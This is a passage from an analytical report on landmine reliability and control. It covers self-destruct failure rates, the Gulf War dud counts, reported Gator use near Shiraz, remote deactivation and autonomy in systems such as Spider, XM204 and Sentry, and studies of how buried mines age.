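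There is also a good physical argument for the backup. A small battery that constantly powers a circuit will run down, and it doesn't take 300,000 trials to establish that. But it is uncertain whether nearly every battery will run down by day 120.

The Army field manual gives a failure rate for self-destruction of 2 to 5 per cent, which is 200 to 500 times the rate the programme office claimed. Both this rate and the figure of 6 in a million mines staying active could be right if the battery backup works nearly every time self-destruction fails. At a 2 per cent failure rate, the backup would have to work in 99.97 per cent of those cases, and at 5 per cent, in about 99.99 per cent. The 20,000 to 50,000 mines per million that failed to self-destruct would still need clearing.

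### The duds in Kuwait

US forces reported using 117,634 self-destructing mines in the Gulf War. Nearly all were Gators, which come in air-dropped bombs that scatter anti-vehicle and antipersonnel mines together. If one in 10,000 had failed to self-destruct, about 12 duds would have remained in Kuwait and Iraq combined.

Kuwait divided its battlefield into seven sectors and paid the company CMS to clear one of them, about 3,100 square kilometres around Al Jaber airbase. CMS employed more than 500 people, about 150 of whom were retired US military bomb-disposal experts. It reported 1,977 dud American mines in the sector and about 118,000 duds from other American submunitions, the small bombs and grenades that larger weapons scatter.

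The count is in one respect a minimum, because US aircraft also dropped Gators in Iraq and GAO had no breakdown by type for the other six Kuwaiti sectors. But multiplying it by seven to estimate the total for Kuwait would be a mistake, because the CMS sector may have received far more than its share of Gators. American aircraft had concentrated them on Al Jaber to keep the Iraqis from using it.

The Department of Defense (2002) rejected the comparison in its reply to GAO's draft. Its best argument concerned the RAAM, an anti-vehicle mine fired from artillery. CMS reported 746 RAAM duds, although US forces had fired only 432 RAAMs. The Pentagon took this as a sign that the company had misidentified munitions and mixed up their names. It also complained that GAO had confused mines with other unexploded munitions, and so suggested a higher failure rate for mines than the evidence supported.

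Another objection was that CMS had reported evidence of mines being used to attack an aircraft, when mines are not meant for that. This objection is weak, because a mine dropped on an airbase can damage a parked aircraft whatever the mine was meant for.

GAO replied that the Pentagon had offered no data of its own to challenge the main finding, that there were a very large number of American duds. A 1996 Army study had used the same CMS data to compare the cost of clearing duds with the cost of fitting better fuzes, and the Pentagon had used that study in a 2000 report to Congress. The Army's programme manager for mines had visited the clearance operation and judged its methods, training and records thorough and accurate. Kuwait paid CMS by the area cleared, not by the item, so the company had no direct reason to inflate the count.

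GAO never resolved the RAAM discrepancy. CMS had labelled the mines "M75", but the Pentagon had no record of using any M75 mines. The Army was also unsure whether it had laid two minefields of an unknown type. Either the company got the name wrong, or the usage records are incomplete, or both.

### The count without the disputed mines

The simplest way to deal with the RAAM figure is to leave it out. The figure for the ADAM, an artillery-fired antipersonnel mine, should probably be left out too, because 185 reported duds out of 432 fired would be a failure rate of 43 per cent.

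| Mines included | Used | Duds reported | Share | Multiple of the claimed 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 117,634 | 1,977 | 1.7% | 168 |
| Without RAAM | 117,202 | 1,231 | 1.1% | 105 |
| Gator only | 116,770 | 1,046 | 0.9% | 90 |
| Gator anti-vehicle mines only | 89,235 | 205 | 0.23% | 23 |

Excluding the disputed mines roughly halves the rate, but it is still about 90 times the rate the Pentagon claimed. The Gator rate would fall to 0.01 per cent only if CMS was wrong about 99 of every 100 Gator duds it reported.

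Pentagon experts suggested to GAO that US forces might have used many thousands more mines than they recorded. That could explain the number of dud RAAMs, since the United States had more than 2.5 million RAAMs in 1990, but it cannot explain the number of dud Gators. The United States had fewer than 700,000 Gators that year, and even if its aircraft had dropped all of them, 1,046 duds would mean a failure rate of about 0.15 per cent, 15 times the claimed rate.

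American aircraft dropped more than three anti-vehicle Gator mines for every antipersonnel one, yet CMS reported 841 antipersonnel duds and only 205 anti-vehicle ones. The antipersonnel mines may have failed far more often, at a rate of 3.1 per cent compared with 0.23 per cent. But the two kinds look alike, and the clearance teams may have confused them. That possibility supports the Pentagon's complaint about misidentification, and it makes the combined Gator failure rate of 0.9 per cent more reliable than either separate rate.

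All these rates would meet the Protocol's 10 per cent limit, which did not exist in 1991. A type of mine can therefore comply with the Protocol even if it leaves many times more duds than its makers promise.

### Mines that never armed

Many of the duds in Kuwait had probably never armed, which would explain much of the gap between the proving-ground results and those in Kuwait. In Gator tests quoted by GAO, 99 per cent of the mines survived hitting the ground. Of the survivors, 97 per cent of the anti-vehicle mines and 95 per cent of the antipersonnel mines armed. At these rates, about 4,000 of the mines dropped in the Gulf War would have landed intact but failed to arm. Some would have blown up after failing the self-test, but the rest could easily account for the 1,046 Gators that CMS found.

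If so, the Pentagon's figure of 99.99 per cent for armed mines and CMS's count could both be right. But the programme office also told GAO that self-destructing mines leave no hazardous mines on the battlefield, which does not follow. One Gator anti-vehicle mine in the tests failed to explode when testers triggered it, then activated when someone picked it up and shook it. A person who finds a mine cannot see whether it ever armed, and CMS's staff treated all their finds as dangerous.

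In a test of the Volcano, which scatters mines from a vehicle or helicopter, 66 of 564 mines failed, or nearly 12 per cent. The failures included 24 duds that had not armed, one dud that could have exploded, six mines that went off early and one that went off late. The 25 duds made up 4.4 per cent of the mines tested, close to the top of the field manual's range, but all but one were unarmed and so less dangerous.

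The hazardous dud casts doubt on the claim that testing left no live mines, though GAO does not say whether the 564 mines were among the 67,000. One dud is weak evidence, because even if only one mine in 10,000 became a hazardous dud, a test of 564 mines would produce at least one about 5 per cent of the time. The late explosion is slight further evidence against the claim, but GAO was looking for records of reliability problems and may have picked an unusually bad test.

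An Army study of July 2000 put the dud rate above 7 per cent for RAAMs with short timers and above 10 per cent for those with long timers. The Selectable Lightweight Attack Munition, a small mine that soldiers place by hand, did not self-destruct at the selected time. The Army temporarily suspended its use and warned troops never to approach one they had armed.

Reviewers should insist that manufacturers report separately how many mines failed to arm, how many armed but did not explode on time, how many of those still responded to a target after the battery's stated life, and how many could explode when someone moved them.

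### Sand, snow and heat

The differences between a battlefield and a proving ground mainly affect whether a mine lands and arms properly. Field manuals quoted by GAO warn that self-destructing mines become less reliable on sand, hillsides, vegetation, snow and hard surfaces. They break apart on concrete or asphalt, which can leave explosive on the road with no working timer. Between 5 and 15 per cent of scatterable mines come to rest on their edges. RAAMs and ADAMs do not arm unless they settle within 30 seconds of impact.

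A mine may sink into snow at an angle that makes its anti-handling device set it off early, which leaves no dud. Deep snow also absorbs at least 40 per cent of the blast. In Kuwait, Marines found that blowing sand buried some surface mines and uncovered other mines. Duds are harder to find under sand, so CMS may have missed some.

The effect of heat is less well established. The only direct evidence from Kuwait is a report by CMS's staff that duds exploded for no apparent reason, and the staff were guessing that heat was the cause.

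Nobody has measured these effects well. *Munitions System Reliability* (Israel, 2005), a report by a Pentagon advisory panel under retired general Kenneth Israel, covers munitions in general, especially those that scatter submunitions. The panel found no systematic way to determine how often American munitions fail in combat, and described the available data as inconsistent and largely anecdotal. It also found that the services often tested munitions in a limited range of environments. These findings are a reason for caution about both sides' figures. CMS's count does not give a precise failure rate, and the 67,000 tests do not show how the mines would perform in a dune or a snowdrift.

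### Mines that have aged in storage

A mine may spend decades in a depot, where its battery can lose capacity, its seals can let in moisture and its solder joints can crack. If the battery weakens, the mine may not arm or may lose power before the timer runs out, and either way it becomes a dud that cannot detect anyone. A damaged timer is worse if the battery still works, because the mine may stay armed after it should have destroyed itself.

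There is little public evidence on this. The Army's stockpile testing programme suspended one production lot of ADAMs after it failed a test, which shows that armies look for such problems and sometimes find them. Israel's panel described an enormous stock of ageing munitions for which the Pentagon had no comprehensive plan. Refitting them could cost billions of dollars and might introduce new faults. The panel also warned that the Pentagon's buying practices were putting pressure on the makers of fuzes and batteries, which a mine needs to destroy or deactivate itself.

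A pooled record such as the 67,000 tests can hide the effect of age. The tests ran for 14 years, and if most of the mines were new, the total is weak evidence about how reliably a 30-year-old mine will work. An army can test samples from its oldest lots, but the evidence for each lot is then limited to the mines sampled from it. Testing 300 old mines from one lot without a failure would support a failure rate below 1 per cent for that lot.

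This matters for mines now on sale, such as the Finnish Sentry, which has an advertised shelf life of 25 years. A buyer can reasonably ask how the manufacturer knows what the electronics will do after that long. Engineers can get an early answer by storing samples at high temperatures to age them artificially, though this may miss faults that develop only over time.

### Russian mines in Ukraine

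There appears to be no count like the one from Kuwait for the Russian self-destructing mines in Ukraine. Several types have timers, including the POM-3, the mine with the seismic sensor. An unexploded POM-3 is evidence of a fault only if its timer should already have run out, and even then the fault may be that the mine never armed.

The original version of the small PFM-1 "butterfly" mine has no self-destruct mechanism, but a later one, the PFM-1S, does. The two look almost the same, so a photograph of a butterfly mine in a garden is evidence of a failed timer only if legible markings identify the mine as a PFM-1S.

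Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many mines Russian forces fired at a place, when they fired them, how long the timers were set for, and how many mines remained after the timers expired. Ukrainian clearance teams can count the remaining mines. The Russian army has the rest of the information, and until it releases its records or someone captures them, claims that Russian timers work well or badly are based on anecdotes.

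### The mines near Shiraz

The United States apparently used self-destructing mines again in March 2026. On 26 March the open-source research group Bellingcat (2026) reported that US forces appeared to have scattered Gators overnight over Kafari, a village near the Iranian city of Shiraz. Three experts identified the objects in photographs as BLU-91/B mines, the Gator system's anti-vehicle mine. Square adaptors on some of them showed that they had come from an aircraft. Bellingcat located several about two kilometres from the reported entrance to an underground missile base, which suggests the aim was to block missile launchers.

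Later reporting strengthened the identification. Four munitions experts consulted by the Washington Post agreed that the mines were BLU-91/Bs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran images appear to show land mines scattered by U.S. forces* (2026). The Open Source Munitions Portal, a database of weapon photographs, has a similar entry (OSMP, 2026), but it comes from the consultancy whose director had already advised Bellingcat. The New York Times confirmed where the mines lay but could not establish when they arrived or who had laid them, according to a Russian summary on the news site Rambler. The United States is the only party to the war known to have Gators, and its Central Command declined to comment.

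In April, Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) asked the Pentagon whether it had used the mines, what it had done about the risk of munition failure, and whether it had investigated the reported deaths. In November, the campaigners' annual Landmine Monitor still said only that US forces "may have used" them, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026).

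Accounts of the casualties differ. One Iranian state agency reported at least one death, while state television reported several, according to CBS News' *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines in Iranian village near Shiraz*. CBS News could not verify the images itself. Witnesses told Dimitri Lascaris, a Canadian journalist travelling with Iranian officials, that a 31-year-old father had died there. Bellingcat cited local reports that a man was killed when he picked up a mine near his car.

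That account fits a mine that was working normally. The BLU-91/B has a magnetic sensor for detecting vehicles and no anti-handling device, but it can still explode when someone picks it up or moves it, because it may sense the change in its orientation. The mine arms two minutes after release, and on the 48-hour or 15-day setting it would still have been live the next day.

On the 4-hour setting, the same death could mean that self-destruction had failed. Lascaris saw four mines in the village. A US Air Force Gator bomb holds 72 anti-vehicle mines, and if 5 per cent of them failed to self-destruct, three or four would remain. In that case residents would have heard dozens of explosions during the night, and investigators could ask them about this. Without knowing the timer setting and the time of the drop, we cannot tell from the deaths whether any mine failed to self-destruct. If the reports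 are accurate, they still show how dangerous such a mine is before its timer ends.

The longest setting gives a clearer test. If the mines fell on the night before Bellingcat's report, all of them should have exploded by about 10 April. Any mine that Iranian teams found intact after that date had failed to destroy itself, whatever setting the crew chose. A dated photograph of such a mine, with a legible lot number, would be better evidence of the Gator's current reliability than the deaths in March.

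## Keeping control of a mine after it has been laid

Even a timer that works may run for too long. While it runs, the army may need to cross its own minefield, the enemy may surrender, or families may start to come home. To stop the mines early, someone has to know where they are, reach them by radio and have the codes to switch them off. If the mines select their own targets, someone also has to keep the stored description of those targets up to date.

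### Minefields that nobody recorded

During the 1991 Gulf War, the US Air Force flew more than 35 missions to drop Gator mines without reporting or recording them, according to an Army report quoted by GAO. Nobody knows the exact number. When the ground offensive began, American units found themselves manoeuvring in Gator minefields they hadn't known about.

Neither the Air Force nor the Navy could accurately track where the Gators lay or how long they would stay live. The procedures for sharing this information were out of date, and many of the people who needed the procedures had never received them. A Pentagon fact sheet described the locations and timer settings as "next to impossible to obtain and pass to ground component commanders". Troops who found a minefield had no quick way to mark it for the next unit.

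It is unclear how many Americans were hurt as a result. Service records attribute none of the 81 US mine casualties to American mines, but they list some of the mines involved as unknown types. A Pentagon document on friendly fire called casualties from friendly minefields a "major problem". The effect on commanders is clearer, since some became reluctant to use mines anywhere their own troops might later have to go.

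A reviewer can look for unrecorded minefields by comparing the munitions an air force has used with the minefields on the army's maps. American aircraft dropped 1,320 Gator bombs in the war, and each should match an entry that gives a place, a time and a timer setting. The time matters as much as the place because US procedures require bomb-disposal staff to wait 22 days after the mines are laid before destroying dud Gators. That period is the longest timer setting plus a safety margin of about half that setting.

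Newer mines can report their own positions. According to Militarnyi's *Czech Republic procures smart anti-tank mines*, the Finnish Sentry has a GPS receiver that shows the operator where the minefield is, and it sends a warning if a mine moves. GPS jamming could make these positions unreliable. Even an accurate map would have helped the units in 1991 only if it had reached them, and farmers usually cannot see an army's map.

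### When the radio link fails

A remote switch works only if the signal gets through. Hills can block it, an antenna can break, and the enemy can jam it by transmitting on the same frequency. The National Research Council warned in its 2001 study that heavier use of radio also makes an army's own transmitters more likely to interfere with one another.

The Sentry uses a mesh network, in which each mine can relay messages for its neighbours, so a command can reach a distant mine by several routes. The operator can control one mine or a whole area from several kilometres away, and encryption makes it hard for an enemy to send false commands. But the network loses relays as mines explode or run out of power, and a working mine at the far edge may then lose contact. The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence says that operators can deactivate the mines temporarily or permanently. Neither its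 announcement nor Militarnyi's article explains what a Sentry does after it loses contact.

That default is important because every radio link fails at some point. Designers have three basic options.

| When the signal stops, the mine | If the enemy is jamming it | If the army that laid it has collapsed | Risk to anyone in the field at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes safe | The enemy can cross | Passers-by no longer set it off | Low |
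| Stays armed | It still blocks the enemy | It stays live until its timer or battery runs out | Unchanged |
| Destroys itself | The enemy has cleared the field | No main charge remains | High |

An army that expects jamming has a strong reason to choose mines that stay armed, but nobody can stop those mines when a ceasefire begins or a column of refugees approaches.

A grace period would reduce the conflict between these aims. Suppose a mine stays armed for 12 hours after the last valid signal and then becomes safe. To open the field, the enemy would have to jam the signal continuously for 12 hours, which would warn the defenders of an attack and give them time to find the jammer. If the defenders were dead or gone, the field would become safe within 12 hours instead of taking up to 15 days.

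This works only if a person has to renew the signal. If a computer sends it automatically, the mines could remain armed long after the soldiers have left the headquarters.

The operator also needs to know that an "off" command has arrived. Suppose each mine has a 99 per cent chance of receiving it, independently of the others, and a patrol's route passes 20 mines. The chance that at least one is still armed is then 18 per cent. If the mines send confirmations, the operator can see which ones have not sent one and send the patrol another way. But the operator cannot tell whether those mines have exploded, have flat batteries, or are armed and out of contact.

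Testers can check how mines respond to losing contact by jamming a field of mines that have no explosive and recording what each one does. They should then restore the signal and check whether any mine rearms itself, because one that does could kill someone who entered the field while it was disarmed.

### The rule for mines at sea

Navies faced this problem before armies did. Mines laid by both sides in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 drifted and kept sinking Chinese boats after the war ended. In response, Hague Convention VIII of 1907 restricted automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. It allows a navy to lay unanchored mines only if they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them, and it requires anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings.

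An anchored mine floats, so it pulls constantly on its cable. If the firing mechanism depends on that pull, the mine disarms when the cable breaks. The cable works like a radio link whose failure makes the mine safe. An enemy can exploit this, since minesweepers clear anchored mines by cutting their cables. The governments that joined the convention still accepted the rule requiring this design, which weakens the argument that no armed force could accept a mine that an enemy can disarm by breaking a link. The comparison is imperfect because a jammer can break a radio link from outside the minefield, while a minesweeper has to enter it to cut a cable.

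The convention was much less strict about anchored mines that stayed where they were. Governments promised only to do their utmost to make these harmless within a limited time. If they stopped watching a minefield, they were to warn shipping of the danger as soon as military needs allowed. Most landmines are more like these anchored mines, because they stay in place while the war moves away from them. The one-hour limit is a useful model for a grace period, but it did not apply to mines that stayed at anchor.

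### When nobody can send the signal

The link to a mine may still work but be useless because the unit with the codes no longer exists. Encryption then blocks a new government or a clearance team as effectively as it blocked the enemy. According to Militarnyi, the Sentry has a mechanism that makes it explode if someone tries to remove it without authorisation. If everyone who could give that authorisation has gone, any attempt to remove the mine could set it off.

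An army can give copies of the codes to a higher headquarters or an ally. It could also deposit them with a neutral body that would release them to clearance teams after the war. But each extra copy gives the enemy another chance to capture the codes. The control equipment is vulnerable too. Spider is a US system of munitions that an operator fires from a distance. In tests, the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) found cybersecurity weaknesses that someone with physical access to the control unit could exploit. An enemy who overran the operator's post would have that access.

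A buyer may also lose the manufacturer's support gradually. By the end of the 25-year shelf life that MilitaryLeak reports for the Sentry, its radios and software will be old, and the company may have stopped supporting them. A buyer can protect itself by obtaining the software, technical documents and spare control units when it buys the mines.

The best way to check that a minefield can be switched off later is to rehearse it. The army lays a field of inert mines, sends away the unit that laid them, and asks another unit to switch the field off using only the written records and stored codes. If the second unit has to telephone the first unit or the factory, the plan depends on people who may not be there. The only safeguard that works even if none of those people survive is a time limit inside each mine that no radio command can extend.

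### Target descriptions that go out of date

A mine's description of the enemy can become wrong after the army lays the mine. An enemy unit may change its vehicles or uniforms, or an ally may arrive with the same type of tank as the enemy's. In either case, the mine can work as designed and still attack the wrong people.

The front line can also move across the minefield, as it did in Iraq and Kuwait in 1991. Before the ground offensive, nearly every tank that came near a Gator mine was probably Iraqi, so a mine that attacked any tank would seldom have hit an American one. Once the offensive started, such a mine endangered American crews. A mine that recognised tank types would have helped in that war because the two armies had different tanks.

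A ceasefire is the hardest change for a mine to detect because it doesn't alter anything a sensor can measure. The same soldiers drive the same vehicles the morning after it begins. Unless someone can reach the mine to deactivate it, it will attack them, and the other side may treat the explosion as a deliberate breach of the agreement.

Errors of this kind are hard to detect from the results. A mine that explodes usually destroys its record of what the sensors measured, and one that lets an enemy pass leaves no trace. Designers can make a networked mine transmit its readings before it fires, so that analysts can see what it attacked and why. A reviewer can also compare the date and contents of the stored description with current intelligence, and check which mines have confirmed receipt of the latest version.

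Designers can also give the description an expiry date, after which the mine becomes safe unless it has received a new description. This keeps a mine from using old information indefinitely if its link fails. But an enemy could try to send a false update, and a hurried update may introduce errors that nobody has tested for. Nor is an update the right response to a ceasefire, when the army needs to switch the whole field off.

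### Spider and the operator who fires

A Spider field has up to 63 control units. Each can hold six small grenade launchers, so one operator may be responsible for up to 378 launchers. The operator's station communicates with the munitions by radio, through a relay if the terrain is difficult.

Spider grew out of a Pentagon programme to replace mines that do not self-destruct. In 2002 GAO reported that the Pentagon expected the replacement to cost more than $507 million, and that work was on hold because officials had not decided whether to include an override switch that would turn off human control and let the munitions explode on contact. According to DOT&E, early versions of Spider let soldiers with authorisation set the munitions to respond autonomously to intruders. By 2009 the Army had removed this option, so only an operator could fire them.

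DOT&E's *Spider XM7 Network Command Munition* reports that the loss of autonomous firing, together with the system's complexity, reduced a unit's ability to control the minefield and fight with it. But the Army fixed two major deficiencies, and after tests in late 2012 DOT&E judged the operator-fired version effective, reliable enough and able to survive in combat. The problems of 2009 therefore did not prove that a minefield needs to fire by itself.

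Spider's upgrade, which came with a new control unit from a different manufacturer, did much worse.

| Test of the upgraded Spider | Missions without an essential failure | Required |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 13 of 20 (65%) | 96% |
| October 2018 | 59% | 91% |

Four months before the second test, the Army lowered the required chance of a station running for 72 hours without an essential failure from 96 to 91 per cent, according to DOT&E. A 30-day minefield lasts ten times as long. If failures are independent, a station that met the lower requirement would have only a 39 per cent chance of lasting the 30 days without an essential failure. At the failure rate in the 2018 test, the chance would be about 0.5 per cent. Soldiers could repair or restart the station after some failures, but they would have to do this while the minefield was in use.

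In the 2018 test, an engineer platoon used Spider in 16 missions to guard perimeters, set ambushes and slow down attackers. The system contributed to the unit's response in 60 per cent of enemy intrusions, a smaller share than the original version had in 2012. The testers also found it vulnerable to electronic warfare, which includes jamming. In earlier development tests, the control unit slowed down so much after 15 days of continuous use that it could not respond effectively to intruders, although it was required to last 30. The software also gave an inaccurate safety warning about the system's state. Soldiers found Spider difficult to use, and their leaders did not trust it.

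These results strongly suggest that the new control unit is at fault. They are only weak evidence against human control, because the original Spider also relied on an operator and had passed. However, they show that an operator with poor equipment may have little real control.

According to Janes, the Army proposed eliminating the Spider programme in its budget request for the 2022 fiscal year, but soldiers may still have used the equipment after that. *US Army Close Terrain Shaping Obstacles*, a set of slides from about 2023 by Armstrong, an officer in the Army's modernisation command, lists Spider among the devices that could set off a newer obstacle.

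### Mines that move to close a gap

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried a more radical approach with its Self-Healing Minefield, in which antitank mines would hop by themselves into any gap the enemy cleared. This would make it unnecessary to scatter antipersonnel mines among them, as armies often do to stop enemy soldiers from clearing a path. GAO put the budget for the research effort that included this concept at $24 million in 2002 and reported that no such system would be ready before 2015. The concept does not appear to have entered service. Armstrong's slides still list the ability to "self heal" after an attempted breach as a future capability.

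Such a minefield might spare civilians on foot, since it would contain only antitank mines. But each hop makes the map out of date, and a lane that was clear in the morning could have a mine in it by the afternoon. The army would need every mine to report its new position, and if the link failed, nobody would know where the mines were. If the mines detect a gap by losing radio contact with their neighbours, jamming could set them moving even when no mines have been cleared. A reviewer would want to know how the mines respond to jamming, and whether an operator can order them to stay put while a patrol or clearance team is in the minefield.

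### The XM204 and the mines planned to follow it

The US Army now calls its mines and related devices "terrain-shaping obstacles". The first of the new generation, the XM204, is an anti-vehicle weapon that sits on the ground in a box and detects vehicles with acoustic and seismic sensors. It then launches a smaller munition into the air, which scans the area below for a target and fires a metal slug at any it finds. DOT&E's *Terrain Shaping Obstacles (TSO)* describes the XM204 as designed to engage heavy and light tracked vehicles autonomously. Some bulldozers and farm machines also run on tracks, so a reviewer should ask how well the weapon distinguishes them from tanks.

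Soldiers have limited control over an XM204 once they have armed it. They can choose among the same self-destruct times as on older US scatterable mines, up to 15 days, but Armstrong lists remote switching only for later weapons. In the Army article *XM204 terrain-shaping munition achieves Urgent Materiel Release*, Chambers (2026) says that soldiers can recover the weapon before arming it.

The Army wanted the XM204 quickly, and the testers concluded that the compressed schedule kept them from judging whether it would work across the range of terrain and weather where it might be used. The weapon did not appear to be on track to meet its reliability requirement. Some soldiers placed it where it could not track enemy vehicles because their training had not properly explained which terrain would interfere with its sensors. The Army planned to buy 500 and have them ready in 2023, but it first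 issued them in December 2025, to troops in Germany. Chambers quotes a general praising the weapon's performance but gives no test figures.

Armstrong's slides describe successors, planned for between 2028 and 2031, that operators could switch off and on. These mines would report their position and any tampering, and would destroy themselves on command. Operators could also change the self-destruct time by radio. That would let an army shorten a minefield's life when the front moves, but if operators can keep adding time, the timer no longer sets a firm limit. A legislator could ask for hardware that lets operators shorten the time but not extend it past a fixed maximum.

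Another device in the slides, the XM343, lets the operator decide when to lay the mines. A soldier carries canisters of Volcano mines to the site and can leave them there for up to six months. If an attack comes, an operator triggers the launch of 24 mines over an area 80 metres square; otherwise, soldiers can collect the canisters. This could avoid leaving live mines on the ground for weeks when they aren't needed, but once the mines have landed, the operator no longer chooses what they explode against.

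The Army wants to move faster. In February 2026, officials told manufacturers at a meeting that they planned to demonstrate an autonomous terrain-shaping system within a year, including autonomous laying and safe passage for friendly troops (Barth, 2026, *Industry experts collaborate to plan successful future for Terrain Shaping*). Britain is providing significant funding.

### Laying 960 mines without a driver

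The United States has tested autonomous mine-laying. On 19 May 2026, at Camp Grayling in Michigan, soldiers remotely fired a Volcano mine dispenser for the first time. Volcano systems on driverless trucks then laid two minefields at once without human intervention, according to *Warfighter milestone* (Chambers, 2026). A full load of up to 960 mines covers a strip about 1,100 metres long and 120 metres wide, with roughly one mine per 140 square metres. The canisters fired in the first part of the demonstration were inert, according to *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* (Sampson, 2026).

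In this system, the truck and the dispenser are autonomous. The Volcano's mines are a Cold War design, and the new truck does not make them any better at selecting targets.

The system could prevent a repeat of the 1991 failure because it automatically records the coordinates of each minefield and adds them to the map that US forces share. The coordinates describe only an area, as they do for other scatterable mines, and EDR Magazine's *Eurosatory 2024* (2024) notes that the density of the mines is hard to control. A reviewer can test the record by laying inert mines, surveying where they land and counting how many fall outside the boundary on the map.

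Taking the engineers out of the truck protects them from enemy fire, but they might have noticed signs that someone was still living in a house inside the planned minefield, such as smoke from its chimney. The commander can compensate by having a drone or a patrol check the ground just before the truck starts, and by keeping someone on the radio who can stop it. The faster a system can lay mines, the less time there is for either check. The Army planned further trials for July at Fort Irwin in California, but it does not appear to have published the results.

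### Should an operator fire, or the mine?

Mines appeal most to armies that are short of soldiers. The National Research Council describes how American commanders in Korea expected to defend ground close to Seoul while heavily outnumbered and with very little warning, and wanted mines to slow the attack. A minefield that selects its own targets can be left unwatched, but an operator-fired field needs someone at the screen day and night, which takes at least three operators working eight-hour shifts. An operator-fired field also needs batteries, relays and a working radio. Testers of Spider, an American operator-fired system, found that the equipment for transporting it and recharging its batteries made it unsuitable for a light infantry company.

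An operator at a headquarters can learn what the mine cannot sense, for example that a ceasefire has started or that a family is on its way to the village, and can hold fire when unsure. This advantage depends on the operator seeing who is there. If the screen shows only that something has touched a wire, a tired operator who has been told to stop an assault may fire at every alert, which would spare no more civilians than the wire alone.

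The two kinds of weapon also fail differently when the link to the minefield breaks down. Munitions that only an operator can fire should then be unable to attack anyone, and the risk falls on the army that chose them, because the enemy may get through. Self-selecting mines that stay armed go on attacking people or vehicles that match their stored rule, and much of the harm may fall on civilians, or on soldiers whose war has ended. This difference is the strongest argument for keeping an operator, and it holds even if the classifier is good.

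For anti-vehicle mines, an army could combine the two by switching the field on only during an attack. If the mines are on for ten hours in a 30-day period, they are live for 1.4 per cent of the time. If civilian traffic is spread evenly over the period, this removes nearly 99 per cent of encounters with a live mine. The benefit is smaller if people flee during the attack, when the mines are on. The mines also have to switch off when they lose contact, which brings back the risk that an enemy will disable the field with a jammer.

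Sentry's remote switch might allow this, depending on its default. The public has little evidence about that default, even though governments are now spending large sums on the mine. Lithuania's first deliveries cost €5.9 million. The Czech contract for at least 10,000 mines could reach 4.08 billion koruna, about $172 million, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Czech Army to receive SENTRY anti-tank mines from Finnish manufacturer Forcit Defence*. Legislators approving such a contract can require the manufacturer to show, using inert mines and a jammer, how long the field stays armed after the operator loses contact.

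## Dealing with mines that remain after decades

Once a mine's battery is flat, its operator can't switch it off and its timer can't detonate it. The explosive stays in place until someone finds it, by searching or by accident.

Mines and other explosive remnants of war, such as unexploded shells and submunitions, killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). That is about 10 per cent more than in 2024 and the highest total since 2020. According to Landmine Monitor 2026, civilians made up 84 per cent of the casualties whose status is known. The total doesn't show how old each device was, but Human Rights Watch links part of the toll to new use of antipersonnel mines, so old minefields account for only some of it.

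### How a mine ages

Water causes most of the damage to mines as they age. It gets in through a cracked casing, a perished rubber cover or a plug that a soldier failed to tighten, and it rusts the springs and firing pin inside. Roots can split the casing and brush fires can damage the seals, letting water in sooner. These findings come from the *Study of the Effects of Aging on Landmines* (2010), run by CISR, a research centre at James Madison University in the United States.

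A mine's explosive usually outlasts its mechanism. Most mines have a small, sensitive charge called a detonator, which sets off a larger and more stable main charge. Damp can ruin the detonator, but a main charge of TNT can stay potent for a century.

Whether ageing makes a mine safer depends on which part fails first. If the spring that drives the firing pin rusts away, the mine can no longer go off as designed. If the part that holds the spring back gives way, the mine may explode without anyone setting it off. *As Mines Grow Old* (King, 2008) describes reports that Czech PT Mi-Ba-III antitank mines exploded in this way during the clean-up after the 1991 Gulf War, killing some people, because a plastic part in the fuze had become brittle. In the Italian TS-50, by contrast, a small inflatable part perishes in hot weather and the mine stops working.

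Clearance teams can work faster if they know which parts of a mine have failed. Most tripwire is iron or mild steel, which rusts through within a few years in a hot, wet climate. By 2008 the HALO Trust had found no working tripwires in Cambodia for several years, so its teams started clearing vegetation with hand-held brush cutters and covered much more ground.

### Mines from Cambodia and Jordan

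The CISR researchers, working with Colin King, a former British Army bomb-disposal officer, dug up live mines in both countries and took 31 of them, 16 from Cambodia and 15 from Jordan, to workshops. They photographed each mine, collected the soil around it, took the mine apart and tested some of the detonators. Laboratories in the United States then analysed the metal, plastic and rubber.

| Mine | Country | Number | Could it still work as designed? |
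|---|---|---|---|
| PMD-6, wooden antipersonnel | Cambodia | 3 | No |
| PMN, antipersonnel | Cambodia | 6 | Some apparently could |
| PMN-2, antipersonnel | Cambodia | 1 | No |
| Type 72, antipersonnel | Cambodia | 6 | Some apparently could |
| M14, antipersonnel | Jordan | 6 | Probably |
| M35, antipersonnel | Jordan | 4 | Three apparently could |
| M15, anti-vehicle | Jordan | 2 | Very probably |
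| M19, anti-vehicle | Jordan | 1 | Yes |
| Mk 5, anti-vehicle | Jordan | 2 | The fuzes could, but the main charges had broken down |

Climate explains much of the difference. The two countries had no type of mine in common, but the team compared Cambodian PMNs with PMNs from Afghanistan, and the Afghan ones were in much better condition. However, the researchers did not know how long each Cambodian mine had been in the ground. Where they had a choice, they also picked mines ranging from the best condition to the worst. The table therefore shows how each type can age, but not what share of the mines in a Cambodian field still work.

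Mines that could no longer work as designed were still dangerous. The wooden cases of the PMD-6s had rotted away, and mud filled a gap between the fuze and the charge. When the team set fire to two of the TNT blocks, both eventually detonated because the remains of the detonators were still inside. A farmer burning off undergrowth could accidentally cause the same kind of explosion. In Jordan, the team found British Mk 2 mines with badly rusted safety levers and judged them too unpredictable to take apart, since a lever might have given way at a slight touch.

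CISR concludes that most mines are losing the ability to function and that few become more dangerous with age. But its researchers found no soil property that reliably predicted which mines had failed. They suggest treating mines like a human population, in which a few die young, most die around an average age and a few live unusually long.

Suppose a type of mine works for 40 years on average, with a standard deviation of 10 years. If the lifespans follow a bell curve, about 23 mines in every 1,000 still work after 60 years. A clearance team that took apart 50 of them would find no working mine about one time in three, so finding 50 dead mines would not show that the rest of the field is safe to walk across.

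### The Falkland Islands

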